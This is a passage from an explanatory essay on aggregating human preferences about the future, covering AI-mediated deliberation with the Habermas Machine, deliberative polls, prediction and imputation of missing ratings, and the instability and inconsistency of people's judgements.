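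5. The models used the critiques to produce revised statements, and people ranked those too.
6. Finally, people chose between the original winner and the revised one.

This took about 15 minutes per question. The election rule avoids one problem with paraphrases, because near-copies of a statement don't split its vote. People in the group rank the leading statements themselves, which corrects some of the model's mistakes, but they never see the candidates that the model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

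To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received brief training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, however, and a professional might have done better.

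Most groups also preferred the revised statements to the originals. The original statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36%.

The researchers then measured whether people's own views had changed. They scored each group by subtracting the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group that split four to one scored 80 − 20 = 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

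In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their level of agreement didn't change. When the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged much as they did when the machine's won, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

Volpe objects to the aim of reaching consensus, arguing that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around it, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" because the participants never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without sharing every view in it.

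In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, concede that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out an agreement. They also warn that a statement written to please a very large group may be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, producing a statement of common ground at each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Ten rounds would be enough for 10 billion people.

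Minority views could disappear during the process, however. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people want above all to settle other planets. If one of them sits at each table, the wish may drop out of every table's statement in the first round. If they fill ten tables, it will reach the second round with unanimous support from those tables. The result would then depend on the seating plan, so the organisers could repeat the process with different seating to see whether the final statement changes.

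People would still have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to spare them this work by having AI representatives deliberate for them, but then people would have no chance to develop their own judgement.

### From a few people to humanity

Revel and Pénigaud describe the result of a deliberative poll as hypothetical because it concerns what the public would think if it were better informed. If 100 people from around the world deliberate on ending ageing and 80 end up in favour, this doesn't show that humanity wants ageing to end, because the rest of humanity has not deliberated. The questionnaire that participants answer before deliberating is better evidence of what people think now.

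The hypothetical claim may mean that another 100 people would reach a similar conclusion after the same briefing and discussions, which researchers can test by repeating the exercise. It may instead mean that humanity would reach the conclusion if everyone deliberated. That is much harder to test, because billions of people debating ageing at once would produce arguments, films and political movements that no small group could foresee.

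Even the more modest claim requires enough people. With a random sample of 100, the margin of error around 80% is about 8 percentage points. Discussion widens it, because people who talk to one another stop being independent of one another. For groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of participants, m is the size of each group, and r measures how alike the answers within a group are. r is 0 if answers within a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. For 100 people in groups of five, an r of 0.25 gives an effective size of 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 50. If r is 1, the effective size is 20, the number of groups.

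A larger deliberation solves this problem, but its briefings can still be slanted. Meta's 6,300 participants all received the same materials, so any slant would have pushed everyone the same way. An advisory committee checked the materials, and more than 80% of participants thought the issue guide was balanced. That is some reassurance, but people are unlikely to notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. A better test would have two rival teams each write a briefing, and give each participant one of the two at random. If both groups reached similar conclusions about ageing, the choice of briefing would matter little.

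Group pressure is another reason for doubt. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing people for a discussion and found that the most extreme opinions in a group moved closer together under all three. This may happen because people hear good arguments, or because they don't like to stand out. Deliberative polls reduce the pressure by letting people answer alone at the end, and the Habermas Machine reduces it by keeping them apart throughout.

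One way to distinguish argument from pressure is to see whether separate groups move in the same direction. In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran an online assembly of 200 people who were representative of the UK population. Small groups used the Habermas Machine to discuss the same nine questions, without hearing from experts. On five of the nine, opinion across the groups shifted in a common direction:

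| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. If people gave in to the majority, positions that were already popular would gain support, as happened with prisons. Majority pressure is a less convincing explanation for the shift on asylum, where support started at 39%. Supporters may still have outnumbered opponents, though, because the scale included a neutral answer.

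All the groups used the same AI mediator, which could have pushed them in the same direction. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the mediator's statements favoured it, and found no clear link. Meta's earlier trial assemblies on misleading climate content offer similar evidence from several countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to run them, reports that separate assemblies in different languages agreed on the top policy options. But these groups also worked from options that the organisers had prepared.

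The new opinions may not last. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) describes the changes in deliberative polls as durable, but only in a brief remark in a review of other people's research. The experiments with the Habermas Machine can't show whether changes last, because participants gave their final answers immediately after the discussions. Researchers have to question both the participants and a control group again months later to find out.

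A view that fades after deliberation may still be informative. Suppose Bo opposes ending ageing, supports it after a weekend of deliberation, and opposes it again a year later. If he has forgotten what he learned, his answer at the end of the weekend is better evidence of his considered judgement, but if he remembers the facts and no longer feels watched by the group, the later answer is better evidence. Repeating the factual questions a year later would help to tell these cases apart.

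Finally, deliberation changes only the participants' minds. If a government followed an assembly's advice to fund research on ageing, the public might still object, and few objectors would change their minds just because 80 strangers had. The government could publish the arguments that persuaded the members and let others judge them. Whether public opinion then moved in the same direction would also test the assembly's conclusion, although a campaign for or against the research could easily confuse the result.

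### Two values in one cell

Meta's first forum could fill about 350,000 cells of a will matrix (6,300 people times 56 proposals), each with one rating from before the deliberation and one from after. It included about one in every 1.3 million people in the world, and all its proposals were about virtual reality. The British assembly on nine questions could fill 1,800 cells, and the 2026 global assembly, with 22 votes, could fill at most about 2,300.

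The table should keep the ratings people give both before and after deliberating. If Bo rated "ageing is ended" −1 before and 1 afterwards, averaging the two would give 0 and wrongly record him as indifferent. Konya and colleagues already attach a date to every rating. A rating given after deliberation also needs a note of the briefing and discussion that preceded it. Without that note, an analyst could mistake a difference between people who have deliberated and people who haven't for a difference between two countries.

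Members of an assembly can reword a proposal until nearly everyone accepts it, so 85% support for the final text doesn't mean 85% support for each part of it. The proposal to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming contains two wishes, and a person might want only one of them. If members also rated each wish separately, before and after the discussion, the assembly would supply new columns for the table and ratings to compare with other people's answers.

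## Filling in the answers nobody gave

Most cells of a will matrix stay blank. In a large consultation, the software never shows most items to most people. Some people see an item but skip it, and some leave before they reach it. Others answer "don't know", and a few refuse to answer.

Whether to fill a blank cell depends on why it is blank. Someone who never saw "ageing is ended" may well have a view that a model could predict, but someone who answered "don't know" may have no view, and a predicted 1 would then be made up. Someone in a dictatorship who refuses to say who should govern in 2100 doesn't want an answer on record, and a correct prediction could endanger them. The table should therefore record why each cell is blank, but researchers often lose this information. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues,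 2026) compared prediction methods on data from several platforms and dropped all neutral votes because Remesh has none. As a result, a person who passed on a Polis statement looks the same in its data as one who never saw it.

### When blanks bias the result

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms that produce blanks, following work by Donald Rubin in 1976. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, define them as follows:

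- Answers are missing completely at random if every answer is equally likely to be missing.
- They are missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on something the researchers have recorded, such as age.
- They are missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer itself.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 support ending ageing and 40 oppose it. The supporters include 40 of the 50 people under age 40 and 20 of the 50 older people. The table shows how much support researchers would measure depending on who skipped the question.

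| Who skips | Answers in favour | Answers against | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everyone, at random | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Half of the older people, whatever their view | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Half of the opponents | 60 | 20 | 75% |

When half of everyone skips the question, the researchers lose precision but still get the right percentage. When older people skip it more often, the overall percentage is wrong, but the percentages within the age groups, 80% and 40%, are still right. Weighting these by each group's share of the population gives the true 60%.

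No such correction works when opponents skip the question. The researchers have 60 answers in favour, 20 against and 20 blanks. They would have this data if all 20 blanks came from opponents, but also if 75 people supported the item, 25 opposed it and one person in five skipped the question at random. They cannot tell from the answers which of these happened.

Blanks are therefore easier to handle when software creates them than when people do. Polis shows popular statements more often, but it chooses them using votes already in the table, so an analyst can allow for this. When people skip an item because they dislike it, the table doesn't record the reason. Online film services have the same problem. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (A, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people avoid films they expect to dislike, so the existing ratings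 are too favourable, and standard prediction methods pass the bias on.

### Four ways to predict a rating

Preference inference means predicting how a particular person would have rated an item. The table below adds two people, Dara and Eli, to the first example of a will matrix. Chen's rating of the last item is still missing.

| | Ageing is ended | Most people live off Earth | Humans keep the final say over machines |
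|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bo | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen | 1 | −1 | (blank) |
| Dara | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eli | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Future S, in which ageing has ended and most people live away from Earth, has a total of 1. Future T, in which humans keep the final say, has a total of 2 plus Chen's missing rating.

**Column averages.** Polis fills a blank with the average of the other ratings in the column, which here is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Future T then scores 2.5 and wins. This method leaves the column's average unchanged but doesn't use Chen's ratings of the other two items.

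**Similar voters.** Dara gave the same ratings as Chen on the first two items, so this method copies Dara's −1 for Chen. Future T then scores 1 and ties with S. The choice of method has changed the result. With more people, the software averages the ratings of several similar voters and gives the most similar ones the most weight.

To find similar voters, the software needs people who have voted on the same statements. In a consultation on the future of Europe that Lequeu and colleagues analysed, 54,421 people voted on an average of 16 statements each, out of 4,366. If the votes had been spread evenly across the statements, two people would have had an average of about 0.06 statements in common, so most pairs would have had none.

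**Latent factor models** describe each person and each item by a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, the model multiplies each number in the person's vector by the number in the same position in the item's vector, then adds up the results. The software starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predictions match the known ratings as closely as possible.

Two numbers each are enough to reproduce the example exactly. The items get the vectors (−1, 1) for ageing, (1, 0) for living off Earth and (1, 1) for the final say. Amina is (0, 1), Bo and Eli are (1, 0), and Chen and Dara are (−1, 0). Chen's known ratings come out correctly:

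ageing: (−1 × −1) + (0 × 1) = 1

living off Earth: (−1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = −1

The missing rating is then (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = −1, the same as Dara's. Nobody defined the two factors in advance, and they may not correspond to any idea a person would recognise.

The prediction depends on keeping the vectors short. With three numbers each, the software could match all the known ratings and still give Chen's blank any value. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* describes an earlier version of Remesh's model, which addresses this by limiting the combined strength of all the factors, so that weak ones tend to disappear. In that paper, Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023) tested the model on about 110 online workers who discussed subjects such as their free time. Its accuracy on hidden votes rose with the number of votes each person cast and levelled off at 70–80% after about 15.

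**Vectors from text.** The first three methods can't predict answers to an item that nobody has rated. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUMP, a model that does this by combining latent factors with a language model. The language model turns an item's wording into a long list of numbers, and STUMP learns from existing ratings how to convert that list into a short item vector. As before, it learns each person's vector from their ratings. The product of the two vectors gives the probability that the person agrees with the item.

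If someone adds the item "machines make all final decisions", STUMP can give it a vector before anybody votes. Ideally, this vector would be close to (−1, −1), the opposite of the one for "humans keep the final say". STUMP would then predict 1 for Chen and −1 for Amina. But language models often place statements about the same subject close together, even if they are opposites, so STUMP has to learn from the ratings which differences in wording reverse people's answers. Lequeu and colleagues therefore also tried a language model that other researchers had trained to place statements close together when the same people support them.

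All four methods learn from the ratings people chose to give, so they repeat any bias in those ratings. The method of A and colleagues partly avoids this by comparing ratings in pairs. It assumes that a person's rating affects the chance of a blank in the same way for every item. For example, if opponents of ending ageing are half as likely to answer as supporters, then opponents of living off Earth must also be half as likely to answer as supporters of it.

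Suppose 40 of the 100 people support living off Earth and 60 oppose it. If half the opponents of each item skip it, the measured ratio of supporters to opponents doubles for both items, from 60:40 to 60:20 for ageing and from 40:60 to 40:30 for living off Earth. The comparison between the items stays the same, because the first ratio is still 2.25 times the second, and that is enough to recommend films. But measured support for living off Earth is now 57%, so a minority looks like a majority. The paired comparisons alone can't reveal this error, because they would be the same if every estimate were higher or lower by the same amount.

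### How many ratings each person must give

The 2022 paper that introduced STUMP claims that the number of ratings needed per person stays constant as the numbers of people and items grow. If that holds for the world's whole population, the will matrix is much more practical than it looks.

Suppose N people contribute one item each, so that the table has N × N cells, and each person gives 15 ratings, the number at which accuracy levelled off in the earlier test. That makes 15 × N ratings in total, or one for every N/15 cells. With 1,000 people, there is one rating for every 67 cells. With 8 billion, there is one for every 533 million or so. At ten seconds per rating, each person would spend two and a half minutes, whereas rating all 8 billion items would take each person about 2,500 years.

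The claim can hold only if a limited number of factors explains people's ratings of all items, however many items there are. Chen's two ratings were enough to predict the third because two factors explained the whole table. In general, it takes at least 50 ratings to work out a person vector with 50 numbers. If new items keep adding factors, people have to keep giving more ratings.

Konya and colleagues raise this issue in two footnotes to their proposal for the will matrix. They suggest, without proving it, that the number of independent factors might have an upper limit, or approach a limit as the table grows. A finite number of observations could then, in theory, reveal an infinite table.

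Some of their own examples count against it. The will matrix can contain items such as "Alice marries Bob". Carol's opinion of this depends on how she feels about Alice and Bob, so her views on ageing or space would hardly help to predict it. Billions of personal wishes like this could require billions of factors. Leaving them out would help, but new technologies can also divide people in new ways. Someone's ratings in 2026 might do little to predict whether they would want digital minds to vote in 2200. Even the largest public dataset of its kind, from the consultation on the future of Europe, has only 4,366 statements, which is too few to show whether the number of factors stops growing.

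### Accurate predictions and distorted totals

Even if 15 ratings are enough to predict most of a person's other ratings, the completed table may misrepresent the group. Lequeu and colleagues tested this on 14 consultations, seven on Polis, three on Remesh and four on Make.org, another consultation platform. The smallest had 126 participants. The researchers hid 15% of the votes, then had each method predict them and fill in the rest of the table.

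They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of "agree" votes that a method predicts correctly, averaged with the same share for "disagree" votes. A method that always predicts "agree" scores only 50%. They then checked whether three features of the consultation were preserved.

One measure was each statement's approval rate, the share of voters who support it. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for each rate from the recorded votes, then checked whether the rate in the completed table fell inside it. If the recorded votes were a random sample, the true rate would fall inside the interval for about 95% of statements. No method reached 95% of statements on any of the 14 datasets.

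They also tested predictions of approval rates within groups, using three consultations that recorded facts such as participants' age, gender and politics. For each statement, they measured the error for the group whose approval rate the predictions got most wrong. For the best method, this error averaged 21.7 percentage points.

Finally, they sorted participants into opinion groups before and after filling in the blanks and compared the groups. The best method averaged 22.9 on a scale where 100 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

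More accurate methods did little better on these tests. Differences in balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in how well methods preserved approval rates, 14% of the variation in how well they preserved opinion groups, and 13% of the variation in their errors about political groups. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, came fifth on approval rates and sixth on group errors. Versions of STUMP were slightly less accurate but offered the best compromise.

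Two methods with the same balanced accuracy can give different estimates of overall support. Suppose 80% of people support a statement. Method A correctly predicts 75% of the supporters and 75% of the opponents, so it predicts "agree" for 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of people. Method B correctly predicts 95% of the supporters and 55% of the opponents, so it predicts "agree" for 0.95 × 80% + 0.45 × 20% = 85%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but A understates support by 15 percentage points and B overstates it by 5.

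Errors about groups' views are especially harmful when organisers look for common ground. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports proposal A and opposes proposal B, while a second group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups passes an ordinary fairness test because it treats the groups equally, even though it erases their disagreement. If organisers rank proposals by their lowest approval rate in any group, the score of each proposal rises from 0% to 50%. Remesh calculates agreement within groups from a completed table, so the peacebuilders' final vote on every merged statement was an important safeguard.

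Some of the measured distortion may come from the tests themselves. Two of the three datasets with group information have only about six votes per statement, and the researchers measured group errors on the hidden 15%. With so few votes, a group's approval rate can be far off by chance, and taking the worst group for each statement makes the average error larger. The researchers left some statements out of this average, which may have reduced the problem. The test of approval rates also treats recorded votes as a random sample. If opponents had skipped a statement, a method that corrected for this would fail the test.

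The only language model asked to predict votes directly was Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. Today's leading models might do better, but using them at this scale would be expensive, since the European consultation alone has well over 200 million missing votes.

Collecting more ratings solves only some of these problems. When the researchers raised the number of known votes per person from 1 to 16 and beyond, balanced accuracy improved and the errors about groups shrank, but the models preserved approval rates and opinion groups no better than before. This weakens the case for a fixed number of ratings per person, because a number high enough to predict individual votes might still give the wrong level of support, and adding more ratings might not fix it. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that some of the errors come from the models rather than from a lack of data.

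### Why a good guess can be a bad replacement

Unlike preference inference, imputation aims to fill in missing answers so that conclusions drawn from the completed data stay valid, with a margin of error that reflects the uncertainty about those answers.

Guessing each person's answer accurately can conflict with estimating the overall share accurately. Suppose 100 answers are missing, and all we know is that about 70% of such people would say yes. Guessing "yes" for everyone gets the most individual answers right, about 70 out of 100, but it puts support among these people at 100%. If we instead give each person a random answer, with a 70% chance of "yes", we get only about 58% right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but the share comes out at about 70%.

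The standard method, multiple imputation, uses random draws of this kind. In one common version, a statistical model predicts a person's missing answer from what the researchers know about them. The software then finds several people with similar predictions who did answer, picks one at random and copies that person's real answer into the blank. It does this for every blank, then repeats the whole process to make several completed tables. The tables differ most where the data give the least information about the missing answers.

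Researchers analyse each table separately and combine the results by rules that Rubin devised:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of tables, W is the average sampling variance within a table, and B is the variance between the tables' results. Suppose five completed tables of 100 people put support for ending ageing at 58%, 61%, 60%, 63% and 58%. The average is 60%. W is about 24 and B is 4.5, so the total variance is 24 + 1.2 × 4.5 = 29.4. The margin of error is 1.96 × √29.4, or 10.6 percentage points. An analyst who filled in the blanks once and treated the guesses as real answers would report only 9.6 points.

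Holtdirk and colleagues compared this method with language models, using more than 5 million imputed answers to four public opinion surveys in the United States and Germany. Some of the American data came from a survey about what the country will be like in 2050. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered it, deleted half of the answers and used each method to fill them in. They then estimated how closely the opinion was related to political ideology, and checked whether the 95% confidence interval contained the value from the full survey. With a sound method, it should do so about 95% of the time.

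The best language model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. For each blank, its prompt included the answers of 100 similar people. These are the success rates on 140 questions from the American panel:

| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Language model with 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
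| Language model without examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Leaving out people with blanks | 96% | 91% | 89% |

The language model's estimates were typically about as close to the true value as those of multiple imputation, but its confidence intervals were narrower and generally missed that value more often. When the researchers repeated the test many times on two questions with another language model, they traced the misses to biased estimates rather than to intervals that were too narrow. The language model's performance also depended more on the subject. In the main comparison, multiple imputation's success rate was at least 86% on every survey, while the language model's fell as low as 76%. Both language models that the researchers examined in detail did worst on surveys about race and about gender and leadership. A run with the language model took about 15 minutes on specialised chips,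 while the statistical methods took a few seconds on an ordinary computer. Stronger language models have appeared since, but they would have to improve on multiple imputation, which is already close to the target whenever blanks don't depend on the missing answers.

The model did worst when it had only a description of the person and no examples, which is the usual setup for simulated respondents. A model predicting answers for a region where nobody has responded also has no examples.

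When the researchers tried 84 ways of prompting another language model, accuracy was again a poor guide to how well the results supported valid conclusions, and the two rankings had little in common. Similarly, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that prompts that improve the match with individual answers can worsen the match with the overall distribution of answers.

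Leaving out people with blanks worked well even when the answers were missing not at random because, as Holtdirk and colleagues explain, this kind of blank needn't distort the relationship between an opinion and ideology. Such blanks do distort the share of supporters, as in the example where 60% became 75%. The paper's test is therefore easier for every method than a test of approval rates would be.

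A will matrix is also much harder to complete than these surveys. Holtdirk and colleagues deleted half of the answers to one question at a time and kept 12 background facts about each person. In a table for all of humanity, nearly every cell would be blank. Multiple imputation would produce completed tables that differ widely, and the margins of error might be too wide to be of much use, though they would correctly show how uncertain the estimates are. Bilich and colleagues report that their model can estimate the share of people who agree with an answer to within about 1.5 percentage points, but this margin is calculated from the model itself, so it is right only if the model's assumptions are.

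### Choosing which items to show

Organisers can rely less on guesses by choosing more carefully what to ask. In the example table, nearly everyone who wants to end ageing opposes living off Earth, and vice versa. Once a new participant has rated one of these items, their rating of the other would add little information, so the software should ask about the final say over machines instead.

In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a procedure that chooses both the questions and the people. A language model estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about people's answers to a set of other questions, and the software picks the most informative one. It then groups similar respondents, puts the question to one person at the centre of each group, predicts everyone else's answer and starts again. On one of three opinion datasets,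 the procedure improved predictions by more than 12% in relative terms (a rise in accuracy from 50% to 56% is a 12% improvement) while asking only 10% of the people per round.

This approach makes better use of people's time, but the table still consists mostly of predictions, and the researchers judged them by accuracy. The people at the centres of clusters are also typical by design, so someone with unusual wishes for the year 2200 might never be asked a question.

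In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) try to choose a short list of statements that represents the participants. Each person votes on only a few statements, but they don't fill in the rest of the table. Their standard is a simpler form of justified representation than the one in generative social choice: if everyone in a large enough group approves of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the list.

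Approval rates alone can't guarantee this. Suppose half the participants approve only of ending ageing, while the other half approve of both settling Mars and settling the moons of Jupiter. All three statements have 50% approval. A list of two has to include ending ageing, because the two space statements would leave half the participants with nothing they approve of. The software can detect this pattern only by showing the same people more than one of the statements.

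If the software chooses in advance who sees which statements, it may need a huge number of participants. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some lengths of list, this number must grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many participants. If the software takes earlier votes into account, doubling the number of statements requires only slightly more than twice as many participants.

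The method starts with any list of the right length. The software shows new participants the statements on the list along with some others. It scores the list by giving each person 1 point for the first statement on it that they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. In the example, the two space statements give half the participants 1.5 points and the others nothing, an average of 0.75. Replacing one of them with the one about ending ageing gives everyone 1 point. The software makes such replacements until no other statement would add enough to the score.

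In tests based on 13 Polis datasets, with 20 votes per person, an improved version of the method met the standard in at least 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements failed the researchers' test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. However, the datasets were missing many votes, so the researchers had to fill them in with a latent factor model before running the tests. In a live consultation, the method would collect the votes it needs from participants.

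Halpern and colleagues doubt that predicted votes could support guarantees of this kind. But their guarantee covers only a list of statements, not the approval rate of every item or how Chen would rate a particular one. It also doesn't cover statements that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them.

Predictions can also help organisers decide what to ask. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, researchers used predicted votes to find points of agreement about how AI assistants should handle subjects such as medical advice. A language model turned these points into draft policies, which experts and members of the public revised. Americans then voted on the finished policies, and 75–81% supported them. Wrong predictions might have made the drafts worse, but the final figures would still have come from real votes.

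### Reporting a range

Analysts can also leave the blanks empty and report every result they allow. In the example with 60 answers in favour, 20 against and 20 blanks, support is lowest if all 20 missing people are opponents and highest if they are all supporters:

lowest support = 60 / 100 = 60%

highest support = (60 + 20) / 100 = 80%

The true figure, 60%, is at the bottom of the range because everyone who skipped the question was an opponent. The range contains the true figure whatever people's reasons for skipping, while the single figure of 75% is right only if those who skipped resemble those who answered. The range can also be enough for a decision. If ending ageing needs a simple majority, it has one. If it needs two thirds, the organisers have to find out more, perhaps by asking a random sample of the people who skipped.

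The range is as wide as the share of blanks, so it soon becomes useless as the table grows. If only a quarter of participants have voted on a statement and 70% of them approve, support among all participants could be anywhere from 17.5% to 92.5%. In a table for all of humanity, almost every range would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

Recording the reason for each blank makes the range much narrower. Suppose the software shows an item to 100 people chosen at random from a very large population, and 60 support it, 20 oppose it and 20 skip it. Everyone else's answer is missing because of random selection, so ordinary sampling theory applies to them. Only the 20 who skipped need the cautious treatment. The range is again 60% to 80%, or roughly 50% to 88% with a margin of error at each end.

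Analysts can narrow the range further with assumptions, as long as they state them. If between a quarter and half of the people who skipped the question are supporters, support among the 100 is between 65% and 70%. Readers who reject that assumption can go back to the wider range. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that language models may be more useful for proposing such assumptions than for filling in the missing answers directly.

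The same reasoning applies to choices between whole lists or futures. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) examines whether a list of candidates represents voters under every possible way of filling in their missing votes, or under at least one. In the table with Amina and the others, Chen's missing rating could be −1, 0 or 1. Future T then scores 1, 2 or 3, while future S scores 1 in every case. T therefore wins or ties whatever Chen thinks, so nobody has to guess the missing rating.

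## Answers that contradict each other

Contradictory answers can cause as much trouble as missing ones. People sometimes answer the same question differently from one week to the next, or give inconsistent answers to different questions. Even when each person's answers are consistent, the majority answers may contradict each other.

### The same question a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with new names for the characters. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". More than half the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma.

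If people change their minds for good reasons, we would expect their new views to last. But when 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. The instability doesn't seem limited to questions about killing, since Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that people's answers to two questionnaires on morality were about as stable as their answers to dilemmas.

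Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in, for example, the years of life they would gain and the time they had waited. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on the three divisive pairs.

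Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the lowest possible figure is 50%. In 20 coin tosses, the more common side comes up about 59% of the time on average.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. Answers changed mainly when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of the patients, and found that choices were less stable when the two patients' weighted totals were similar. They also trained a separate prediction model on each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. Some of this difference between models comes from the modelling, because even models trained on a perfectly consistent rule matched only 89% of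 the time.

Neither study asked about the far future. Many people may be torn over whether ending ageing would be good, and they have no experience of it to draw on, so their ratings could well change more often than the ratings in these studies did.

Random errors affect totals less than individual answers. If 80% of people support an item and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, a poll will show about 72% in favour (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14). The poll still shows correctly that a majority supports the item, but about one in seven individual answers is wrong.

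### Wishes that don't fit together

A person can also contradict themselves within a single sitting. Imagine that Bo cares about health, freedom and untouched nature, and that three possible futures compare as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A | B | C |
| Freedom | B | C | A |
| Untouched nature | C | A | B |

Bo looks at two futures at a time and chooses the one that does better on most of his values. He chooses A over B for health and nature, B over C for health and freedom, and C over A for freedom and nature. His rule is sensible, but his choices go round in a circle, so whichever of the three futures a government picks, he would rather have another.

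Ratings can't reveal such a circle, because numbers always form an order. If Bo rated the three futures, the result would be a ranking or a tie, and the conflict would not show. The way of asking can also reverse an order. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people in which the moral ranking of two actions could change depending on how people were asked, even though the methods should have given the same result.

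Other conflicts arise when people want an end but reject the only means to it. Amina rates "ageing is ended" 1 and "scientists run risky experiments on people" −1. If ageing can't end without such experiments, a future with both and a future with neither each score 0, so she appears indifferent between them, although she may feel strongly about both ageing and the experiments. Her highest-scoring future, in which ageing ends without the experiments, is impossible. Her ratings are logically consistent and conflict only because of a fact about medicine, which she may not know or believe.

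### Consistent voters, inconsistent majority

In the next example, each of three voters has a perfectly coherent view:

| | Ageing is ended | Births are unrestricted | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority wants each thing, but a majority also rejects having both. If we count yes as 1 and no as −1, each of the first two columns adds up to 1. A will matrix with only those two columns would give the future with both things a score of 2, and that future would win even though two of the three voters reject it. Adding the third column, which adds up to −1, lowers its score to 1, which ties it with the futures that have only one of the two things.

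*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in courts and workplaces. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that staff can afford the sacrifice. Yet all three vote against it, because each rejects a different one of these points.

List and Pettit prove that no other voting rule of a similar kind can avoid the problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the opposites of these claims. Each person accepts either a claim or its opposite, never both, and accepts whatever follows from their other judgements. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be equally rational while meeting three conditions:

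- It works for every possible combination of rational individual views.
- It gives the same result if any two people swap their views.
- The group's judgement on a claim depends only on what individuals think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The three voters show why. Two of them accept "ageing is ended", two accept "births are unrestricted" and two accept "not both". A rule that treats all voters and all claims alike must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. So is rejecting them all, because that means accepting that ageing continues and births are restricted, but also that ageing is ended and births are unrestricted.

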